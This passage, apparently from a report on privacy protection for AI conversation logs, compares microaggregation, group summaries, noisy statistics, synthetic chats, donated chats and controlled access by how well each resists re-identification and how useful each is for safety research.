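Microaggregation can reduce how many raw conversations researchers need to read. A company could first give a team a grouped version of the whole log, with averages for age, usage habits and numbers of refusals. The team could find where repeated attempts after a refusal are most common, then request a few hundred of those conversations instead of browsing hundreds of thousands. Averaging the details attached to each conversation would also make it harder for the sociologist from Ennis to recognise Aoife, provided the text didn't identify her.

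The groups could be smaller than in a public release. A company might accept k = 5 for ten vetted people who have signed contracts but want several hundred for the public. The smaller groups would let researchers see rarer behaviour. The company could also keep the groups fixed for the length of a project, so that nobody could compare different versions. If someone stole the grouped file, they would get averages instead of conversations, although uniform groups would still reveal what their members had in common.

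The table compares the methods on the assumption that the company chooses a small ε for each user wherever it adds noise, and that it checks all results before they leave controlled access.

| Method | Uniform groups | Outside knowledge | Repeated release | Planted records | Value for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggregated records | Weak | Weak for facts the company didn't average | Weak unless groups stay fixed | Weak | Totals and comparisons |
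| Group summaries with a minimum size | Weak if the summary points to its members | Moderate | Moderate, since summaries don't follow users | Weak without secret sampling | Common problems, in outline |
| Noisy statistics | Weak for patterns that many users share | Strong | Strong until the ε values add up | Strong | Totals, but not rare events |
| Artificial chats from a model trained with noise | Weak for patterns that many users share | Strong | Strong until the ε values add up | Strong | Preparing studies, not proving that something happened |
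| Donated chats | No groups to exploit | Weak if the text leaks | Weak, since each donation adds clues | Fake chats distort results but expose nobody | Whole histories from a self-selected sample |
| Controlled access to real logs | Moderate, with checks on results | Weak against a researcher who recognises someone | Moderate, if staff track past results | Moderate, with checks on results | Highest, including rare cases and exact wording |
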